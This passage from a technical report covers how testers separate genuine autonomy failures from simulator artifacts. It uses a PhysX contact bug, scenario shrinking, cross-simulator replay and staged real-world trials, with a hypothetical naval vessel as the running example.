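Suppressing an ejection shows that it mattered, but not why it happened. In the can task, PhysX typically reported that the can and the basket wall overlapped by about 21.5 millimetres. In the recordings, the two were typically 15 millimetres apart at the start of the simulation step, and the can moved less than a millimetre during it, so the reported overlap was false.

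Zhou and colleagues next ran PhysX's contact code on its own, feeding it the recorded positions, and it returned the same false contacts. The code looks for the closest points of two shapes by building small triangles from their corners. It rejects a triangle as too thin to use if

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7},$$

where $ab$ and $ac$ are two of its sides, measured in metres. The left-hand side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives $(0.018 \times 0.018)^2 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$ and fails the test, although it isn't thin at all. The wall of the basket consists of pieces about that size. After rejecting the triangle, the code stops early with the wrong points and picks a face on the wrong side of a piece. It then reports the gap plus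 the thickness of the piece as an overlap. Removing 21.5 millimetres within 4 milliseconds takes 5.4 metres per second, which is close to the typical recorded jump of 4.4.

A later version of PhysX uses a threshold of $2^{-46}$, which rejects such a triangle only if its sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre. With that threshold, all 20 false contacts the team had traced disappeared, and four real contacts kept their depth.

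The team then put the new threshold into the benchmark's engine and reran the model. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of runs with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The success rates alone are moderate evidence. Among the starting scenes that both engines shared, the model succeeded on eight only in the repaired engine and on two only in the released one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The disappearance of the artifacts is stronger evidence. On 39 other tasks the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes out of 780 compared with 721.

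Zhou and colleagues also compared five models on a real two-armed robot. The released engine ranked a model called HyVLA first, though it came fourth on the robot. The repaired engine ranked the models in the same order as the robot trials, apart from a tie at the top. This match could easily change, because each model had only 30 attempts on the robot and the top four succeeded between 20 and 24 times. In the repaired engine, HyVLA came fourth with 94 successes in 100 runs, but over 300 runs it succeeded in 96.7 per cent, which would have put it third.

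The new threshold fixes only one cause. On RoboDojo, where PhysX runs on a graphics processor, the engine reported a false contact 13 millimetres deep between a tube and a rack. The team went back to the step before the contact and changed one setting at a time. Moving the calculation to the computer's main processor removed the contact, as did building the rack from different shapes. Switching off a map of distances around the rack left every number identical, which ruled that feature out as the cause. The team has not yet found the faulty code.

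### Four scores for the same runs

Testers who know which runs contain artifacts still have to decide how to count those runs. Zhou and colleagues compared four ways to do this on the five container tasks, where 59 of LingBot-VA's 260 runs contained an artifact.

| Score | Treatment of runs with an artifact | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded verdict | Every ejection is the model's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
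| Replayed | Use the verdict from a replay with the short limit | The model would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Excluded | Drop them | They are no harder than the other runs | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New runs | Run the model again with the limit always on | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

On replay, 21 of LingBot-VA's failures became successes and 10 of its successes became failures, a net gain of 11 successes in 260 runs. The excluded score is so high because 40 of the model's 44 failures contained an artifact and were dropped, whether or not the artifact caused the failure. Excluding runs with artifacts also reverses the ranking of the two models.

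The new runs show how a change can alter the task. LingBot-VA's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 per cent with the limit always on, although only two of the original 20 runs had contained an artifact. The limit apparently interfered with contacts that the task needed. The navy would make a similar mistake if it damped every boat's motion to stop position jumps, because the boats would also become slower to turn.

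Zhou and colleagues prefer the replayed score as a single estimate. Yet LingBot-VA's 98 per cent in the repaired engine is much closer to its excluded score, probably because the repair removed every ejection and let the model respond to what happened next. Exclusion gave a close estimate here because so few failures remained after the repair. It would not do so for a system whose genuine failures tend to occur in the same runs as the artifacts.

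### Shrinking a scenario to what the failure needs

Testers can also change the scenario. One of the vessel's collisions might involve 20 minutes of sailing, three boats, waves, rain and radar noise, most of which may be irrelevant. Delta debugging, a method devised by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, removes parts of a failing test as long as the test still fails.

The program divides the test into parts and runs each part alone, then runs the test with each part left out in turn. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the program continues from that version. If none fails, it divides the test more finely. For the vessel, it might find that the last 10 minutes are enough to reproduce the failure, then the last two. The vessel still fails without the rain, but it passes safely without the second fishing boat, so the program puts that boat back. The program stops when removing any single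 remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing version may exist, because the program doesn't try every combination.

Each of these decisions normally rests on a single run, which doesn't work for flaky failures. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* therefore runs each reduced version 30 times. It groups the failures by type, tracks the most common type, and accepts a reduction only if statistical tests indicate that this failure occurs at least about as often as before and has similar characteristics. A faster variant tries one run first, does 30 only when necessary, and backtracks if it has removed too much.

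The study tested these methods on a lift system with a full day of traffic (3,105 to 6,558 passengers) and on a small rover driving around three simulated circuits. The faster variant had a lower typical running time in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. On two of the rover's circuits, the typical shortened test from the faster variant failed in every repeat.

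The study's explanation is that random differences have more time to build up in a long run, so cutting the irrelevant part leaves less to vary. That seems plausible, although the method also favours this result by rejecting reduced scenarios that fail clearly less often. Shrinking the scenario may make a collision that appears in one run in ten much easier to study, but the new rate applies to the shortened scenario and doesn't estimate how often the collision would occur in the original.

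Shrinking a scenario while preserving only its most common type of failure is risky when that failure may be an artifact. If a scenario usually ends in a simulator glitch and occasionally in a genuine steering failure, the program will keep the conditions that produce the glitch and may delete those that produce the steering failure. Testers should shrink the scenario separately for each type of failure.

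A shortened scenario can also fail for a new reason. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) generate variations of known driving failures and check whether the original mechanism is still present. They stress that two collisions with the same label can come from different interactions. After each reduction, testers should therefore compare the events leading up to the collision, including any implausible events, with those in the original recording.

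Shrinking can make it easier to see whether a failure is genuine, though it doesn't decide the question. If all that remains is one boat that jumps sideways while on a steady course in calm water, the testers have a short test to send to the simulator's developers. They have a better reason to examine the autonomy if two boats remain, crossing from opposite sides while the vessel switches back and forth between them.

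### Changing the autonomy's settings

Controlled reruns can also locate a fault inside the autonomy software. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that most modules of a driving system run in every scenario, so listing the code that ran doesn't narrow the search much. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead look for the smallest change that prevents an accident, first in the vehicle's surroundings and then in the software's settings.

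In one case, a car stops dead in a roundabout. The method replays the scene and changes the objects around the car. When it removes a red truck ahead, the car drives on, so the truck is the trigger. The method then puts the truck back and changes the settings. Raising the speed limit makes no difference, but the car drives on when the threshold for emergency braking is raised. The software brakes when the estimated need to brake is above 0.1, and the truck looks slightly like a red traffic light, which raises the estimate to about 0.2.

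Feng and colleagues tested two driving systems. The larger, Apollo, has 1,114 settings, too many to try blindly. They compare the messages between modules in the accident run with those in the accident-free run, and find the module whose messages diverge first. They then search only that module's settings, which cuts the number by 85.8 per cent on average. Without this step, their search found nothing in 12 hours. Both searches also penalize changes that alter the run too much, since otherwise the easiest way to prevent an accident is to stop the car from moving.

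In tests on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, the method identified a responsible setting for each of 10 types. In the other two, the software lacked a needed capability, such as avoiding vehicles that approach from the side or behind. If the software is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, the method can identify the trigger but not a faulty module or setting.

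Feng and colleagues took all 144 accidents from earlier studies that had confirmed them, and they never changed the simulator. On unsorted candidates, their method could attribute a simulator error to the autonomy. If a solver error moves a fishing boat 30 metres into the vessel's path, a larger safety margin might well prevent the collision, and the search would then report the margin as the faulty setting. Testers should look for implausible events before changing the autonomy, and treat a setting that prevents the failure as a possible remedy rather than proof of the cause.

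### Recorded actions and live decisions

Replaying recorded commands works well for the can because the ejection comes at the end, after the robot has let go. The vessel's artifacts may come earlier. Suppose a fishing boat jumps 20 metres towards the vessel, and the vessel swerves to port and hits a second boat. If the testers suppress the jump but replay the recorded rudder commands, the vessel will still swerve and hit the second boat, so the verdict won't change even though the jump caused the original collision.

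The alternative is to let the autonomy take over just before the artifact, but its behavior varies between runs, which can change the outcome. Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the ejection in each of the 21 can failures. With a cap on the can's speed, 15 runs succeeded, but 10 succeeded with the physics unchanged. A team that tried only the cap would have credited it with all 15 successes. The vessel's testers should run the unchanged version alongside the changed one, and repeat both if the collision doesn't happen on every run.

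Replaying recorded commands in a repaired simulator has a similar problem. When Zhou and colleagues did this, 34 of the 40 failures with an artifact passed. But 27 of 197 clean successes failed, because the new threshold also changed ordinary contacts when the robot gripped objects, so the recorded commands no longer fit. They therefore ran the models live to measure the effect of the repair.

### Simulators that testers can't inspect

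Tracing the can's ejection to one constant required access to every physics step and to the engine's source code. A navy may have neither, because a contractor owns the simulator or because the simulator's models of enemy weapons are secret even from the people testing the vessel. None of the studies described here used a defence simulator, so we can only infer how much of the method would carry over.

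Testers can still shrink a scenario by changing its inputs, and they can usually alter the messages between the simulator and the autonomy. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes briefly changing the messages between a driving system's modules, for instance by hiding an obstacle for one second. The technique is meant to measure how good a set of tests is, but it can also help find the cause of a failure. If the vessel's radar blanks for two seconds before a collision, testers could insert the missing echoes and see whether the vessel still hits the boat. Shin warns that random variation in the simulator can make it hard to tell whether such a change had any effect.

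Statistics can help when testers can't hold everything else constant. Foster and colleagues used CARLA to try a technique from causal inference called an instrumental variable. Suppose the navy wants to know how radar delay affects the vessel's closest approach to other boats. The computer's workload affects both, but the simulator doesn't report it. The testers can add a random extra delay to each run and log when the radar images arrive. If each added second increases the actual delay by 0.8 seconds on average and reduces the closest approach by 4 metres, then each second of actual delay reduces the closest approach by $4 / 0.8 = 5$ metres. This works only if the added delay is unrelated to the workload and affects the closest approach solely through the actual delay. The division also assumes straight-line relationships. The result is an average over many runs, so it can't show what caused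 a particular collision.

If the testers can't rerun the scenario, they must work from the recording alone. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for autonomous heavy vehicles that diagnoses incidents from recordings and ranks their possible causes. The navy could use such a ranking to decide which explanation to examine first, but confirming that explanation would take a different simulator or a trial at sea.

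## Replaying candidates in other simulators and at higher fidelity

A controlled rerun keeps nearly all of the original simulator, including any errors nobody has thought to look for. A simulator written by a different team probably contains different errors. If one of the vessel's collisions also happens there, the navy has more reason to think it is genuine, provided both simulators ran the same scenario.

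### Translating the scenario

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes moving a driving test between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the test, a car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Moving even this very simple test took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit.

They had to convert the initial state because the two programs used different coordinate systems, heading conventions and units of speed. A vessel's initial state also includes its rudder angle, the phase of the waves and the tracks its software has already built. If the navy copies only the last two minutes of a 20-minute run and the software starts with an empty list of tracks, it faces a different problem from the one it failed.

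The behaviour and appearance of other actors also differed. PreScan's default pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped her arms like a sprinter. These differences could affect the result because the system under test had to recognise pedestrians. Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows from the PreScan scene to make the two scenes more alike, but mountains still hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC.

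Timing was harder to match. PreScan exchanged data with the detection software synchronously, but Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not the software was ready, and about one in five messages were lost. The team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and kept the most common result. They concluded that the lost messages were too similar to the messages around them to matter.

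The failure check also needs to be translated between simulators. If one simulator compares simplified hull outlines and the other calculates contact between detailed hulls, a light scrape may count as a collision in only one of them. Testers can avoid this mismatch by applying the same rule to the positions recorded in both, but any mistake in the rule then affects both results.

Replaying a candidate in another simulator sometimes requires changing even the autonomy software. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested neural networks that steer a car from camera images, and trained each network on images from every simulator it would drive in. If the navy retrained the vessel's camera network for a new simulator, it would no longer be testing the software that failed.

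Testers can check a translation on scenarios that the system should pass. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes running three driving systems ten times on each of 16 preset roads in three simulators. None of the cars failed, and their distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres. For the vessel, testers might use a full turn, an emergency stop and a run past a moored boat.

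### Why copies drift apart

Suppose the vessel goes 2 per cent faster in the second simulator. At 20 knots, it is 12 metres, or one vessel length, ahead after one minute. The fishing boat then appears at a different bearing, so the autonomy may turn later or to the other side. That turn changes what it detects next, and the two runs soon have little in common. Engineers call this a closed loop because each decision affects the inputs to the next.

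Borg and colleagues ran an open-loop test, in which the system only warned the driver and never braked, so its decisions couldn't change the car's path. Copies of the same scenario still diverged between simulators. The researchers ran an optimizing search 40 times in each simulator and collected 400 dangerous scenarios from each. They counted a failure when the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected. They then replayed every scenario in the other simulator.

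| Failures found in | Replayed in | Failed again | Pedestrian detected | No longer a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Of the 175 failures that disappeared, 130 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough for a dangerous encounter. Those replays therefore show little about the detection software.

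The table also shows that the rate of agreement between two simulators can depend on which one is used first. Starting with Pro-SiVIC would suggest that nearly all failures carry over, while starting with PreScan would suggest that most don't. Borg and colleagues did not compare either simulator with a real car, so we can't tell which conclusion is closer to the truth.

In both simulators, though, every scenario with the car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour or more was a failure. The navy may therefore learn more by checking whether its vessel fails in the same kinds of situation in both simulators than by matching individual collisions.

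How closely replays agree also depends on the score being compared. The pedestrian's distance from the warning zone in front of the car differed by less than about a metre in roughly seven out of eight replays. The time to collision, taken from the simulated sensor, differed by 3.5 seconds or more in 49 per cent of replays in one direction and 30 per cent in the other.

Testers can reduce drift by making the other actors respond to the system under test instead of moving at fixed times. In Sorokin and colleagues' braking scenario, the pedestrian sets off when the car reaches a chosen distance, so a slightly faster car still meets the pedestrian. Similarly, a fishing boat could turn when the vessel is 200 metres away. But the boat then follows a different path from the original, and the replay may not reproduce a failure that depended on the original path.

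### Searching for the failure again

Another solution is to use the copied scenario to guide a search for the matching failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) does this with the backward algorithm, a training method that learns from one recorded example.

Adaptive stress testing first finds a collision in a crude, fast simulator. The detailed simulator then replays the recorded disturbances, stopping ten steps before the end, and a search takes over from there. The vehicles are close together by then, so the search has to find only the last few disturbances that cause a collision. Each time it succeeds, it starts again four steps earlier, using what it has learned, until it can produce a failure from the beginning of the run. Because the search can depart from the recording at every stage, it can correct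 for differences between the simulators.

Each starting point gets a limited amount of training, and if five in a row produce no failure, the method rejects the candidate as spurious. It begins near the end of the candidate trajectory, where runs are short, so many rejections should take little computing time.

Koren and colleagues tested it on a simple driver model approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table gives the number of steps the search took in the detailed simulator before it found a failure. In the fourth column, the search began with the neural network it had trained in the crude simulator.

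| What the crude simulator simplified | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Starting from the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth the pedestrian's track | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No laser-scanner model | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The method also needed 25,600 to 112,000 steps in the crude simulator, so it saves time only if those steps run much faster than high-fidelity ones. In a trial with DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, it found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, after 265,450 steps in the crude simulator. The paper gives one figure for each method in each case, so we don't know how much luck contributed.

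A rejection by this method can be wrong. Koren and colleagues mention several cases in which the search found no failure when it started from the trained network but found one when it started from scratch. A team that tried only the trained network would have wrongly rejected those candidates. The researchers recommend starting from the trained network, then from scratch if that search finds nothing, but they don't report how often the rejection rule is wrong.

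A success also needs checking. The search can change the disturbances, so it may find a different failure from the original. Because it optimizes within the detailed simulator, it can also exploit that simulator's errors, just as the first search exploited those of the crude simulator. The navy should compare the events leading up to the two collisions before treating one as confirmation of the other.

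Koren and colleagues add that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no counterpart in the crude one. A search that starts from failures found in the crude simulator could miss them.

### Reporting only the failures that simulators share

Biagiola and colleagues proposed using two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings, when testers have no accurate model of their own vehicle. They generated roads in BeamNG and Udacity, ran each road in both, and grouped similar roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group they multiplied the two failure rates:

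$$p_{\text{combined}} = p_1 \times p_2.$$

If the car never fails on a group in one simulator, the combined rate is zero, whatever happened in the other.

They compared these predictions with failures in a third simulator, which models a small electric car called the Donkey Car. They tested three steering networks, each trained once on simulated images and once on images altered to look real. In four of the six cases, the combined failure rate correlated better with the rate in the Donkey Car simulator than either of the first two simulators' rates did alone. The gains were modest, with the correlation rising from 0.65 to 0.71 in the clearest case, and in one case the combination did worse than either simulator alone. The comparison shows only how well two simulators predict a third, though earlier research found that steering angles in the Donkey Car simulator closely matched those of the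 physical car.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates may help to rank groups of roads, but the product is a poor estimate of how often the car fails. If the car fails on half the roads in a group, and both simulators show this correctly, the product is 25 per cent. If the failure rate is 10 per cent in each simulator, the product is 1 per cent.

MultiSim, the tool described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tests every road in two simulators during its search and favours roads on which the car leaves its lane by a similar distance in both. To check the results, the researchers took up to three failures from each group of similar roads and reran each one five times in a simulator that the search hadn't used. They called a failure "valid" only if it occurred in all five reruns. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared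 with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator.

However, failures from single-simulator searches faced a stricter test. They had to recur in two further simulators, while failures from two-simulator searches had to recur in only one more. If a failure has an independent 70 per cent chance of recurring in each of two simulators, it has a 49 per cent chance of recurring in both. The extra check alone could therefore explain most of the gap between 70 and 47 per cent. Single-simulator searches also generally found more failures in total. For one driving system, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many valid failures as searching with the best pair of simulators.

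The averages combine very different results for different driving systems. With the BeamNG and Donkey pair, 99 per cent of failures passed for one system, 98 per cent for another and about 25 per cent for the third. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, shows only a favourable comparison, with 99 per cent for MultiSim, 90 per cent for digital siblings, and 62 and 46 per cent for the two simulators alone. The navy can't assume that a simulator pair that works well for one vessel will work for another.

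### Crude simulators as a filter

Running every scenario in two simulators takes a lot of computing time, so Sorokin and colleagues built SimFusion, a tool that predicts when a low-fidelity simulator will give the same verdict as a high-fidelity one. It uses the low-fidelity simulator in those cases and the high-fidelity one otherwise. To train the predictor, they ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving system, and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

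Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, or about ten. The high agreement is therefore a poor guide to how often a failure in the cruder simulator also occurs in the other.

The SimFusion paper states in its text that failures appearing only in the detailed simulator were much more common than failures appearing only in the crude one, but the formulas and percentages in a footnote imply the opposite. The footnote also appears to swap the two systems, because its "Autoware" figures work out to 62.2 per cent agreement and its "FrenetiX" figures to 78.5 per cent. If the footnote's formulas are right, 6.5 per cent of the crude simulator's failures recurred in the detailed simulators for one system and 9.3 per cent for the other. If the text is right, the figures are 11.3 and 25.4 per cent. Either way, most of the crude simulator's failures did not recur, though all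 four percentages depend on the ten or so failures that appeared in both simulators.

The crude simulators missed failures as well. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator and that SimFusion had not sent to the detailed one. When they ran these in the detailed simulator, 20 per cent failed in the braking scenario and 16 per cent in the FrenetiX highway scenario. In Borg and colleagues' study, 38 of the 171 scenarios in which the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan failed in Pro-SiVIC.

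A team that replays only its failures will never notice this, so the navy should also replay a sample of runs that the vessel passed, especially near misses.

SimFusion is still useful for finding failures quickly. It found about twice as many as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches in the crude simulator found no failures that recurred in the detailed one.

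### Replaying the 200 collisions

Suppose, as before, that 20 of the vessel's 200 candidates are genuine and 180 are artifacts. The navy replays them all in a second simulator, which reproduces 80 per cent of the genuine failures and 10 per cent of the artifacts. It confirms 16 genuine failures and 18 artifacts, 34 in total. It rejects the other 166, which include four genuine failures. Among the confirmed candidates,

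$$\text{genuine share} = \frac{20 \times 0.8}{20 \times 0.8 + 180 \times 0.1} = \frac{16}{34} \approx 47\%.$$

The replay raises the genuine share from 10 per cent of all candidates to 47 per cent of confirmed ones, so it is a good way to decide what to investigate first. But a confirmed collision is still slightly more likely to be an artifact than a genuine failure, because artifacts far outnumbered genuine failures before the replay. Only 2.4 per cent of the rejected candidates are genuine, but closing them all would dismiss a fifth of the vessel's genuine failures.

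Both reproduction rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Second simulator | Genuine reproduced | Artifacts reproduced | Confirmed | Genuine among confirmed | Genuine among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80% | 10% | 34 | 16 (47%) | 4 of 166 |
| Shares a major error with the first | 80% | 50% | 106 | 16 (15%) | 4 of 94 |
| Leaves out conditions that matter | 40% | 10% | 26 | 8 (31%) | 12 of 174 |

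In practice the navy would see only that 34 candidates recurred and 166 didn't. It would get the same counts if none of the 200 were genuine and the second simulator reproduced 17 per cent of artifacts. To estimate the rates, it needs to replay cases it knows to be genuine or artifacts, such as collisions or near misses from past sea trials and artifacts it has traced to a bug. None of the cross-simulator studies here measured these rates, because none had data on which failures a real vehicle would have shown.

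### Errors that simulators share

Two simulators can give the same result because they share an error. Udacity and Donkey both run on Unity, a commercial game engine, so MultiSim's three simulators are not fully independent. Simulators with different engines may still use water drag values from the same table, or both omit radar echoes from waves because both teams found them hard to model.

The test setup can introduce shared errors too. The replay doesn't test anything the navy copies from one simulator to the other. If a fishing boat starts inside a pier, it will start there in both simulators. If the failure check models the vessel's bow as square, it will report a collision in both when two boats pass safely.

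Adding a third simulator helps only if its errors differ from the second's. Suppose the navy replays the 34 confirmed candidates in another simulator that again reproduces 80 per cent of genuine failures and 10 per cent of artifacts, independently of the second. It should expect to keep about 13 genuine failures and two artifacts. But if the third simulator shares the error behind the 18 surviving artifacts, it will reproduce all of them. The genuine share falls from 47 to 42 per cent, because the extra test removes another three genuine failures and no artifacts.

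A second simulator that differs in the part under suspicion is therefore a better choice than the most realistic one overall. If the testers suspect the hull contact calculation, they need a simulator that calculates contact differently, and a cruder radar model may not matter. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on physics and mechanics, while Pro-SiVIC specialises in sensors. Which of the two is better depends on the question being tested.

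### When the more detailed simulator is wrong

SimFusion's evaluation treats the detailed simulator as correct, which is convenient for measuring the tool but risky for deciding which failures are genuine. CARLA, the detailed simulator in two of the three scenarios, ran in steps of 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second moves 1.5 metres. The braking scenario counted a failure when a moving car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian, so a brief near miss could occur between two recorded positions and go uncounted.

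A more detailed simulator also requires more data. Suppose the navy buys a simulator that calculates the water flow around the hull, but has never compared it with live trials. Live trials have shown that its simpler, original simulator is adequate in daylight and waves of up to a metre. If the two give different results for a collision in those conditions, the navy has more reason to trust the simpler one. Outside those conditions, it has no good reason to trust either.

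A detailed simulator can also produce a pass for the wrong reason. Its radar model might create a false echo that makes the vessel slow down and happen to miss the fishing boat. The candidate now passes, but the weakness that caused the original collision remains. Testers should therefore investigate why a candidate passed on replay, as they would a failure.

When two simulators give different results, the testers can often find where the runs first diverge. If the vessel's speed differs before any other boat comes near, the cause is probably the motion model. If the boats follow the same paths but the radar detects the fishing boat in only one simulator, the sensor models differ. The navy can then compare that model with live data, such as a recorded stopping distance, without staging the collision at sea.

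### Failures labelled "invalid"

In the MultiSim paper, a failure is "invalid" if it doesn't recur in the other simulators. The label has some justification when the simulators have equivalent capabilities, as the paper's definition requires. But the paper also reports that the car steered less effectively in Udacity than in the other two simulators. A failure caused by limited steering might be genuine for a real car with the same limit, even though the other two simulators would not reproduce it.

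SimFusion's developers, two of whom also worked on MultiSim, interpret disagreement differently. They treat a failure that appears only in the detailed simulator as a real failure that the crude one missed, whereas MultiSim's rule would label the same run "invalid". The interpretations differ because the studies make different assumptions about their simulators, so a tester can't tell whether a failure is real by counting how many simulators show it.

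The label is also biased against intermittent failures. If a genuine failure has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in each run, in every simulator, it has only a 33 per cent chance of appearing in all five reruns. MultiSim reran its single-simulator failures five times in each of two simulators, and the chance of appearing in all ten reruns is 11 per cent.

Discarding cases where simulators disagree can also remove borderline failures. MultiSim trained a program to predict these disagreements and used it to discard such roads before running them. In one example, the discarded roads lay between those where the car clearly failed and those where it clearly passed, so a slight difference in steering or friction could change the result. The real vehicle may well fail on some of these roads, and they show developers where its safe limits are.

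Biagiola and colleagues prefer shared failures because testers can check only a few failures in the field. This is a good practical reason to investigate shared failures first, but not to close the others. If the vessel collides in one simulator and passes in another, at least one of the two safety results is wrong. The testers should record the candidate as "not reproduced", along with the name of the second simulator and the reason for the difference if they know it.

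## Reproducing candidates on the real system

A collision that recurs in a second simulator may still be an artifact, because both simulators can contain the same error. A trial with the real vessel avoids that problem, but the navy can't stage 200 of them. Even on land, one scenario takes a lot of work. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that about eight people spent half a day setting up a single pedestrian crossing on a test track. Two practitioners interviewed for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) said such preparation often took two weeks to a month. Testers therefore usually replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages and save full trials for a few candidates.

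### From the simulator to the sea

| Step | What is real | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The vessel's software and computers | Whether the failure survives real processing delays | Sensors, motion and other boats |
| Recorded sensor data | Radar and camera recordings, perception software | Whether the software misses a boat in real data | What happens once the vessel reacts |
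| Surrogate vehicle | A smaller or cheaper craft with the same software | Whether the software can steer a real craft | Effects of the vessel's own size, weight and sensors |
| Range test with virtual opponents | The vessel and the sea | Whether it steers into danger | Whether it would detect a real boat |
| Full live trial | Everything that safety allows | Whether the vessel fails in the conditions of that trial | All other conditions |

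Suppose that in one of the 200 collisions the vessel turns two seconds too late to miss a fishing boat. The testers first run its software on the vessel's own computer, connected to the simulator. If the simulation had been running too fast for the software to keep up, the delay should now disappear. If it doesn't, they can feed radar recordings of real fishing boats to the tracking software and measure how long it takes to detect them. This step tests detection but not avoidance, because the recording still shows the view from the old course if the vessel turns.

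The order of the steps isn't fixed, and practitioners told Song and colleagues that they return to earlier ones as the software and scenarios change. Full-vehicle tests also need their own preparation, such as fitting extra cameras, positioning units and equipment that reads the vehicle's internal signals.

### Finding the cause by replacing simulated parts

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) show in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* how these steps can locate an artifact. They tested a small car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks in four ways. The first was pure simulation. In the second, the real car drove but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles blended in. The fourth used real obstacles.

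One driving system was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles, planning a path and following it. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left its lane. The hard course had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

| System and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles | Fully real |
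|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The neural network's failures on the hard course were artifacts, probably caused by the simulated images, since replacing these with real images stopped the failures (see table). The simulator also modelled the car poorly. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent too far, and its left turns were 45 per cent too tight, but substituting the real car didn't stop the failures.

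The simulator missed the modular system's failures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the detection software and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs. The fault was therefore in detection, which the simulator's clean sensor data had made too easy. In the second column, the car failed two of eight runs, but it hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place than in reality. Testers should therefore compare the failures themselves, because the count alone would suggest partial agreement.

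These are small samples. The researchers also kept running the fully real tests on the hard course until they had at least four successes, so the modular system's 50 per cent failure rate is only a rough estimate.

In a larger comparison, the simulator sometimes understated and sometimes overstated the severity of the real outcome. For *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16-scale car and a simulated copy of it around the same track while disturbing the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise. They ran one real and one simulated lap for each of the 285 combinations of three steering networks, 19 kinds of disturbance and five strengths. The outcome was equally severe in 58 per cent of the combinations, worse on the real car in 27 per cent and worse in simulation in 15 per cent. The car left the track for good in 191 real laps and 152 simulated ones.

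The pattern reversed when Stocco and colleagues used an optimizer to design an image disturbance that would mislead a particular network. The simulated result was worse in 16 of those 36 settings, and the real result was worse in none. They think real images are too variable and noisy for such a precise attack to work as well. The result also fits the argument that optimization finds weaknesses that exist only in simulation, although they optimized the image pattern and not the traffic. They ran one lap per setting, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance. They also had to train separate networks for the real and simulated cars, so the software was not identical.

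Their data also help testers choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. Of 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap, 25 produced a failure on the real car. Stocco and colleagues measured how much each network's steering commands varied when they switched off random parts of it, and treated high variation as a sign of uncertainty. Running only the 42 most uncertain settings on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

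### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont and colleagues tested a full-size car running Apollo. In their scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, and the pedestrian hesitated partway before walking on. They built a detailed simulated copy of a test site in California and ran 1,294 versions of the scenario in it, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they stopped. In about 2 per cent of these runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

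They then repeated seven of the cases on the real track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

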